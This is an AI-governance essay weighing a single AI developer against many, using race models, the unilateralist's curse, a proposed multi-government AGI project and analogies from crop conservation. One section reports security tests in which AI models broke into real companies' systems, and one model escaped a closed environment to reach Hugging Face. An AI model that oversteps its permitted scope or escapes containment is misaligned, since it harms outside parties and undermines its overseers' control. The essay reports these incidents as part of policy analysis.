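If each developer independently has a 2% chance of a serious safety failure, the chance of at least one failure is 2% with one developer, 9.6% with five and 33% with twenty. Adding developers has the opposite effect for an emergency service that needs only one working AI system, because it becomes less likely that every system fails. Nine careful developers cannot offset the harm from a tenth whose model helps someone start a pandemic.

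The formula leaves out time. A single developer that runs a 2% risk every year also reaches a cumulative risk of 33% after 20 years. The formula also assumes that p stays the same however many developers there are, which is doubtful. Either competition or monopoly might make developers less careful.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a reason to expect developers to be less careful when there are more of them. In their model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

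A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, almost any team can overtake the others by dropping precautions.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams choose the same safety level and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

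s = μ / (en).

Doubling the number of teams therefore halves their precautions. If μ is at least en, teams take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is:

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
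| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually means more risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. But in the middle row, where skill matters a lot, more teams means less risk. Only weak teams take risks there, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

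AI companies probably come closest to the bottom row, because public benchmarks show roughly where each of them stands. In that case, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, capped at 1. A lead that passes to a different company every seven weeks is presumably small, so the model predicts few precautions.

Several of the model's assumptions favour consolidation. In the model, the first powerful AI ends the race, and a team suffers for its carelessness only if it wins, so customers and courts don't punish it. A lone team takes full precautions, which remove all the risk, and no winner abuses its victory. A real monopolist could make mistakes however careful it was, and it might still be racing a foreign rival.

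Politicians sometimes talk as if they were in such a race. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes President Trump giving "whoever wins AI, wins!" as his reason for not slowing AI development.

Risk in the model can also fall without mergers. Rivals who trust one another more, or share technology, have a lower e. Researchers could also raise μ by favouring approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. This is a safety reason to keep more than one paradigm available, since people can't move to a safer one if it no longer exists.

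### The unilateralist's curse

Having many developers can be dangerous even if none of them is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take a step such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates the step's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person decides for the group.

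In 1859, Thomas Austin, a wealthy farmer, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose a step has a true value of −1 and people's estimates of that value have errors with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would wrongly take the step 16% of the time. If any of four people can take it, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. The release of an open-weight model fits this pattern because one developer's decision is enough and nobody can recall the copies.

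A monopoly would remove the unilateralist's curse by leaving only one decision-maker, but a majority vote would do better. If one person wrongly takes a harmful step 16% of the time, five such people with independent errors would vote for it only about 3% of the time. They would also approve an equally beneficial step 97% of the time, compared with 84% for one person. The argument therefore supports joint decisions about dangerous steps more than it supports having one developer. The vote works only if the losers accept the result and the voters judge independently, since five laboratories relying on the same test results would hardly be better than one.

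Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people who cannot hold a vote could imagine how one would go, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. The curse also works in reverse, so a group in which every member has a veto will block too many good steps.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support Bostrom and colleagues' argument. They accept that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and one of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. But they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that some extra boldness was useful.

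The objection is strongest for acts that would harm few people if mistaken. If the abolitionist Benjamin Lay had been wrong, he would not have endangered millions, but a developer who mistakenly releases a model that helps people make biological weapons could. The curse therefore gives good reason to restrict a few irreversible acts, but little reason to restrict who may try an unusual architecture.

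### Four laboratories and one tester

In 2026, models from four rival developers broke into outside companies' systems during security tests run by the same firm, Irregular. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must find hidden information on a simulated network. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that Irregular had accidentally left a route open to the internet, and the models attacked real systems that they treated as part of the exercise. Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems, and Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems. Meta and OpenAI each disclosed a similar case.

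*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Irregular called Meta's case "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. Irregular later said the same about Google's. The three developers had separate owners, staff and models but shared a tester, so one mistake affected them all.

Sharing a tester was one problem. Another arose in a different test, when OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to leave a closed environment and reached Hugging Face's systems.

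Competition seems to have helped uncover the testing failures. Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face by checking more than 141,000 test runs, and found incidents going back to April, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Two of the three organisations involved had not noticed them. A sole developer would have had no rival's disclosure to prompt such a search.

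Having several developers also allowed some comparison of how their models behaved. Google said that Gemini stopped each time it realised it had entered a real company's system. Anthropic's model did not, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If Google's account is right, Anthropic could learn something from Gemini's training. But competition did not lead Google to announce its incidents. Irregular told Google about them in late July, and the public learned of them in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

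### Security, oversight and time to pause

A single project would have fewer security systems for thieves to break into and could spend more on each. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts this advantage but argues that it is smaller than it looks. A project that held the West's best AI would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. It could also give attackers more ways in if it had more staff and buildings than the separate projects combined. Governments could instead provide strong security for several companies, or require it of them. Forethought thinks centralisation would probably keep out weaker thieves but might not stop China, which would have more reason to try.

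Oversight would probably cost less too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project (2025)* proposes an internal audit unit and a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. Five developers would need five sets of these experts. But the experts in a single project would all work for the organisation they were judging, and if they resigned in protest, there would be no comparable project to hire them.

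The most valuable thing a monopoly could offer is time to investigate problems, because a developer with no rivals could pause without losing its lead. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) argues that pausing for even a few months at a time could help greatly once AI begins to improve itself quickly.

Events in 2026 suggest that competing companies can pause, but perhaps not for long. OpenAI halted some of its model development for two weeks, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. They would have had less reason to want a joint slowdown if any company could safely stop alone for as long as it liked. But supporting a slowdown in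 principle is much easier than agreeing on who must stop, for how long, and who checks. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, preferred to let each company decide when to pause.

Even a Western monopoly might find it hard to pause. Forethought points out that merging Western projects could prompt China to speed up its own work. If the government had created the project to beat China, pausing it would also be politically difficult, even if it had a comfortable lead.

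Governments could also arrange a pause without merging the developers. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal for the United States to halt the most advanced AI development for one month when models reach certain capabilities, and to draft treaties with other countries during that month. Forethought says it is unclear whether this could be enforced.

### What a single project would take away

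Forethought worries most about concentrated power. Rival developers have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct, for example if a company secretly trained its AI to obey one leader. They also have to sell good AI to outsiders to stay in business. A single project would have no such rivals and no need to sell to outsiders, and it would probably work so closely with the government that neither could restrain the other. A small group might then find it easier to seize power permanently.

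Legislators could limit the project's right to lobby or require it to share its models with other companies. But a project with enough power might ignore these policies. Competition is harder to abolish by decree because several organisations would each have to lose their independence.

A single project would also spread its mistakes to everyone. If its developers gave their AI a subtly wrong idea of fairness, every court and school that used it would rely on the same wrong idea. After the corn blight of 1970, farmers recovered because breeders still had a different kind of corn. Users of a single project could fall back only on its older models, which might share the fault.

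Forethought concluded in 2024 that centralisation is "probably net bad", but it was more confident that nobody should be very sure either way. Its researchers would change their minds if governments could secure only one project, or if regulation failed to restrain competition among several. They put the probability of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer a single project. They also think how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

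Competition can limit later generations' choices too. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. One of his examples is agriculture, which spread through competitive pressure rather than by plan. He names three conditions that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between countries, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. If none of them holds, successors might inherit dozens of AI developers that all have to make similar choices to survive.

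### An international project

By January 2026, Forethought had come to favour one kind of centralisation. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively calls a project run by several governments the best feasible option. This conflicts less with the 2024 analysis than it seems, because the main danger identified there was a project tied to one government. Concentration of power is still one of the main doubts in the later work.

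The proposed project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Members would agree to ban the most advanced training runs outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's parameters, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders. This resembles the vote that lifts the unilateralist's curse, except that the United States could block any major decision by itself, because the other members together would have only 48% of the votes.

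To protect against an American takeover, the founders would split the encrypted parameters among themselves, and leaders in each founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If each leader could use a switch alone, the unilateralist's curse suggests that somebody would eventually stop the project by mistake. That may be acceptable, since restarting a data centre is much easier than reversing a coup.

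Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improved quickly enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, so it matters a great deal who founds it. The essay favors a coalition of democracies over a project that includes every country, arguing that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases representation far more than going from there to eight billion. It also acknowledges that neither arrangement represents most of the beings who matter, because most of them do not exist yet.

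The project would fix each country's share of votes so that no country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps by creating digital people. But the shares could become very unfair as populations changed. The proposed remedy is a temporary first treaty, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

Consolidation could also be partial. One paper in Forethought's series suggests restricting only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI's ability to do AI research, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. Many developers could then keep working on AI for medicine or education. The paper leaves open whether engineers can separate the abilities neatly.

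### Weighing catastrophe against lock-in

An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Each developer independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, lock-in follows with probability 30% under one developer and 10% under five. If L is the cost of lock-in as a fraction of the cost of a catastrophe, the expected costs are:

- one developer: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.30 × L
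- five developers: 0.096 + 0.904 × 0.10 × L

They are equal when L is about 0.37, so five developers are better if lock-in costs more than about 37% of what a catastrophe costs. Changing one assumption at a time moves that threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Catastrophe risk with one developer | Catastrophe risk with five | Five are better if lock-in costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
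| None | 2% | 9.6% | 37% of a catastrophe |
| Half of each developer's risk has a cause they all share | 2% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Racing raises each of the five developers' risk to 5% | 2% | 22.6% | 95% |
| A monopolist with no rivals to expose its mistakes has a 4% risk | 4% | 9.6% | 28% |
| The five share a paradigm, so lock-in is 20% likely | 2% | 9.6% | 67% |
| A monopoly with an expiry date has a 15% chance of lock-in | 2% | 9.6% | 134% |

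If five developers would all fail on the same occasion, having more of them creates fewer new chances of catastrophe than if they failed independently. Correlated failure therefore strengthens the case for five developers here, although it usually weakens the case for diversity. This holds only if sharing a weakness does not increase each developer's own risk, as sharing a careless tester might. A shared paradigm also makes it less likely that any of the five will offer successors a real alternative.

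Racing has the largest effect among the changes that raise the risk of catastrophe. If it pushes each developer's risk above about 5.3%, having one developer is better than having several, unless lock-in is worse than a catastrophe. So rules that prevent a race could do more for pluralism than adding another competitor.

The value of L depends on what gets locked in. A permanent dictatorship might well be more than 37% as bad as a catastrophe. Being stuck with transformers when a better paradigm was possible would probably be far less bad, and on the original numbers consolidation is worthwhile if that is all it risks. If the catastrophe is human extinction, even a fairly bad lock-in may seem much better, because people would at least be alive. MacAskill's view that the best future is a narrow target is a reason to treat lock-in as worse than that, since a civilisation could survive and still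 permanently lose most of what it might have achieved.

The last row of the table makes a temporary monopoly look very attractive, but only if the monopoly ends. Governments extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely when its original term ran out. An AI project able to stop everyone else from training advanced models might also be able to ignore its own expiry date.

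## How can alternatives be kept available at a bearable cost?

A government can leave later generations some alternatives without paying for several rival developers or accepting the risks they add. It can store an alternative, or pay a few people to keep using it. Plant breeders rely on both methods for old crop varieties. Seed banks hold samples in cold storage, and some farmers still grow the same varieties.

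### Storage and continued use

Bellon, Dulloo and colleagues (2017), in *In situ conservation*, describe seed collections as "frozen snapshots" of crops at the time of collection, whereas crops in the field keep adapting. After repeated droughts in the Sahel, traditional pearl millet had become smaller and completed its life cycle sooner than millet from the same places 27 years earlier. Farmers who grow old varieties also maintain their knowledge of how to select and manage the seed. But Bellon and colleagues accept that the evidence for conserving crops in fields is still fragmented.

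Direct comparisons of stored and farmed crops give mixed results. McLean-Rodríguez, Costich and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic diversity and selection signatures in maize landraces compared across 50 years*, compared 13 samples of Mexican maize held in a seed bank since 1967 with maize that the same families were growing in 2017. Overall diversity was similar. The field maize had 3.1% fewer genetic variants, but it showed signs of continuing selection, perhaps because farmers preferred wider kernels and larger ears. *Influence of ethnic traditional cultures on genetic diversity of rice landraces* compared 24 pairs of rice samples, and in 71% of them the farm sample had more gene variants than the stored one. In Moroccan barley, however, stored samples kept rare genes for mildew resistance that farms had lost, according to *Conserving Plants in Gene Banks and Nature*.

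People can also stop using an alternative. Of the 66 families who gave maize to the seed bank in 1967, only 12 were still growing traditional varieties 50 years later.

Storing AI models is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fits on one ordinary hard drive. Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, held about six petabytes from more than 5,000 platforms in May 2026, according to its co-founder, Di Cosmo (2026). That is roughly as much data as 3,000 models of that size.

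Skill is the main thing lost in storage. Physics Today distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they have not written down and perhaps cannot. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that if nuclear weapons designers retired without training successors, making new weapons would be more like reinventing them than copying them.

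Something similar soon happened with Fogbank, a secret material in an American warhead. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, Fogbank's makers had kept few records in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had since retired or left. The report found that problems with Fogbank cost $69 million and delayed the warhead's refurbishment by at least a year. Lost knowledge was only part of the cause, because a new factory also opened late and managers did not use a pilot plant as planned. The first refurbished warhead was ready in 2008, so the knowledge could be recovered, but doing so was expensive.

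Anyone with suitable computers and software can run a stored model, but reviving a paradigm means training new models, which takes people who know why training runs fail. Archives may therefore be enough to preserve models and text collections, but paradigms and governing institutions need at least a few people who still work in them.

### Weitzman's ark

Even cheap conservation has to compete for money. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, looked for a formula that would help conservation agencies decide which species to protect first. His Noah has an ark too small for every species, and taking a species aboard improves its chance of survival. Noah gives each species a score,

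R = (D + U) × ΔP / C.

D is how distinct the species is from the others, and U is its direct value to people. ΔP is how much protection raises its probability of survival, and C is what the protection costs. Noah boards the species with the highest score first and works down the list until the ark is full.

The same formula can rank AI projects. These numbers are invented, with costs in arbitrary units:

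| Project | D | U | ΔP | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another provider of a familiar architecture | 1 | 8 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.0045 |
| A small unconventional research line | 6 | 1 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.42 |
| A minority-language text collection | 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.4 |

The provider is the most useful of the three today but ranks last by a wide margin, mainly because it costs so much. Even if the subsidy turned certain failure into certain survival, the provider would score only 0.09. The research line would beat the provider's original score of 0.0045 even if it were not distinctive at all. The order of the research line and the text collection is less certain, because their scores differ by a factor of only about six and every input is a guess.

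Under Weitzman's assumptions, the best plan fully protects a few species and gives the rest only minimal protection. It can even favour a species that is already safer. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) gives his example of two species with survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, where the same money would raise either probability by 0.01. Suppose each species has 10 unique genes and they share another 20. Spending the money on the safer species saves an expected 0.01 × (10 + 20 × 0.99), or about 0.30 genes. Spending it on the more endangered one saves only 0.01 × (10 + 20 × 0.01), or about 0.10, because the shared genes will almost certainly survive in the safer species anyway. The more endangered species would be the better choice if it had about 30 or more unique genes.

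For AI, this suggests funding a few alternatives properly instead of giving a little to each, and prioritizing a fragile paradigm only if it can do much that safer ones cannot.

### What the ranking leaves out

In *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014) think Weitzman's formula suits gene banks and zoos better than natural habitats, because it ignores how species affect one another. If a predator and its prey are equally valuable, protecting the prey may help both. They show that counting such effects can reverse a ranking of conservation priorities.

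AI projects affect one another too. For example, a software tool that lets unusual methods run on ordinary chips might have D and U both equal to 1, a ΔP of 0.3 and a cost of 5, which gives it a score of 0.12 by itself. If it also raised the survival probability of two research lines like the one in the table by 0.1 each, its score would be (0.6 + 1.4) ÷ 5 = 0.40, almost as high as theirs. A new laboratory could instead lower an existing one's survival probability by hiring away its only experts.

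Courtois and colleagues also question the assumption that each further gain in survival costs the same. Threatened Australian birds become more expensive to protect as their risk of extinction approaches zero, which is a reason to spread money more widely. When AI projects have a minimum size, however, there is reason to fund fewer of them, because a provider with half the money it needs may achieve nothing.

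A project's distinctiveness also changes as others disappear, so a funder should compare whole sets of projects, as methods like *I-HEDGE* aim to do. For example, a second collection of Luganda text adds less than the first, unless the first is lost. Somebody also has to decide what counts as survival, because the Luganda collection could last for centuries on a disk after people had stopped speaking the language.

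The formula doesn't determine how large the budget should be, and it accounts for danger only if the person using it includes danger in the inputs. A model that helps people make weapons might have a D of 3 and a U of −5, and would then score below zero however little it cost to store. Politics will also distort the inputs. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999), Weitzman and the economist Andrew Metrick found that large, furry or feathered animals attract most conservation money. In AI, the money may go to national companies with famous founders.

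### What governments and developers can do

Seven instruments could keep alternatives available:

| Instrument | Diversity it mainly protects | Main safety risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Public research funding | Paradigms | Current tests and rules may not fit new methods |
| Public computing | Providers, and some paradigms | More groups can train capable models |
| Preserving retired models | Very little, beyond one provider's older models | Thieves may take old models with weaker safeguards |
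| Open weights | Providers | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Buying from several suppliers | Providers | More companies handle sensitive data |
| Interoperability and competition rules | Providers | Rivals may be afraid to agree on safety limits |
| Expiry dates in AI laws | Governing institutions | A useful safety rule may lapse |

Most of them protect providers, although another provider of a familiar architecture scored worst in the example. Only research funding mainly protects paradigms.

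### Public research and computing

In June 2026, UKRI, Britain's public research funder, announced two laboratories that will share up to £60 million. SOFAIR, led by University College London, will explore new architectures and models that run on widely available hardware. BOLD, led by Oxford, will look for AI learning methods that do not need vast central data centres. Each gets about £8 million at first, and the rest depends on an assessment planned for autumn 2026.

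Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research* reports that the original plan was for one laboratory with £40 million over six years. If the larger sum also covers six years, each laboratory will have about £5 million a year, which is enough for small trials but not for training a leading model. The most valuable part for later generations may be the £2 million per laboratory for at least ten doctoral students, who will learn tacit knowledge that an archive cannot hold.

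Neither laboratory has had time to show results. A vice-president of Google DeepMind chaired the panel that assessed the applications, and the University of Oxford lists Nvidia and AMD among BOLD's collaborators. Their expertise is useful, but people who have succeeded with the dominant paradigm may be poor judges of which alternatives deserve support.

Both laboratories hope to make AI that needs fewer chips. Their success would create a safety problem, because proposals for international inspection depend on powerful AI needing many chips in a few places. A funder could reduce the risk by requiring tests for dangerous abilities before a laboratory publishes a model.

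Britain also gives companies time on public supercomputers. Its £500 million Sovereign AI unit offers start-ups up to a million processor hours each, according to *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, an announcement from the technology ministry, DSIT. DSIT's *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026) describes a smaller scheme for open-source developers and values 160,000 processor hours at just over £500,000. At that rate, a million hours would be worth about £3 million.

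In April 2026 the UK's Sovereign AI unit awarded computing time to its first six start-ups, which work on subjects such as biology, national security and simulated worlds, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups*. There is little record to judge yet. The unit aims to work like a venture capital fund, so it is a doubtful source of money for neglected paradigms, which are neglected largely because they offer little profit soon. A grant of computing time has one safety advantage over cash, because the government can inspect how a company uses the machines.

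### Retired models and open weights

When a company stops offering a model, the public often loses all access to it. The model that ChatGPT launched with in 2022 is no longer available, according to the website vale.rocks. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would keep the parameters of every model it had publicly released. It called this a "small and low-cost first step".

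Keeping a model in use costs much more than storing it, and running costs rise roughly in line with the number of models on offer, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first Anthropic model to go through the full retirement process described in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic still kept it available, as an exception, because it was popular, but did not promise to do the same for later models.

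Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomes the company's promise to preserve its models but objects that the promise lasts only as long as the company, and outsiders would most need the models after the company is gone. He suggests arranging for others to take them over until it is safe to release them. Padilla, who used to work at the Internet Archive, wants research libraries, AI companies, charities and governments to preserve AI together. Libraries would need much better security than they have for books, since one theft could release a dangerous model permanently.

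Copies of an open-weight model can outlast the company that made it. The developer bears the cost, and such models have so far stayed close behind the leading closed ones. But having a model's parameters isn't enough to build another like it. The definition of open-source AI requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system (Di Cosmo, 2025). The EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for open models whose developers publish the parameters and details of the architecture and use, even if they don't publish the data. The Swiss model Apertus comes with its training code and data recipes, which would give later generations far more to work with than parameters alone.

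Open release is the hardest of the seven instruments to reverse. A developer could freely publish the code and data recipes for small models, and deposit the parameters of dangerous models with several secure archives in different countries. Later generations could decide whether to release those parameters, though each archive would be another target for thieves.

### Purchasing and competition rules

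Public agencies can keep alternative suppliers in business by buying from them. Sovereign AI helps its start-ups find early government contracts. Suppose an agency spends £10 million a year on AI and gives a tenth of the work to a second supplier that charges 20% more. It would pay an extra £200,000, or 2% of its AI budget, plus the cost of staff who can work with both systems.

Cursor's dispute with OpenAI suggests that a second supplier is worth paying for. But an agency should ask which base model each supplier uses, or it may pay extra for two versions of the same one. It should also send the second supplier real work, because if it never uses the contract, it may be unable to switch when it has to.

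Interoperability rules make switching cheaper for customers. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud companies from charging customers to switch to a rival. Such rules cost governments little, because companies bear most of the expense. Mobile phone users in many countries can already keep their number when they change company. Similar rules for AI would make it easier to leave a bad provider, but they would not create different kinds of AI, and customers could also move more easily to a provider with weaker safeguards.

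Competition authorities can block mergers or attach conditions to them. The US Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could lead to either outcome or to no action. Competition law can also hinder safety efforts, because rivals who agree to delay their products may look like a cartel. Governments could allow publicly supervised agreements about specific dangers while still forbidding agreements on prices or customers.

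### Expiry dates

A few AI laws already carry expiry dates. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which created a state office for AI policy, would have expired in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027. This one extension shows that expiry dates can work without disruption, but it gives little evidence of whether legislators would let a bad law expire.

Renewal takes up legislators' time and leaves companies unsure which rules will apply. It also gives opponents of a good law regular chances to end it by doing nothing. If each renewal had a 10% chance of failing through deadlock, the law would have a 41% chance of lapsing within five renewals (1 − 0.9⁵). For rules against catastrophic AI, it would be safer to require a vote on a fixed date but keep the existing rule in force until legislators replace or repeal it.

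Automatic expiry makes more sense for exclusive privileges, such as a single project's right to train the most advanced models. If legislators did not renew that right, it would end and other developers could apply to train such models, still subject to the safety rules. Only developers that had kept enough skilled people and computers could take advantage of this.
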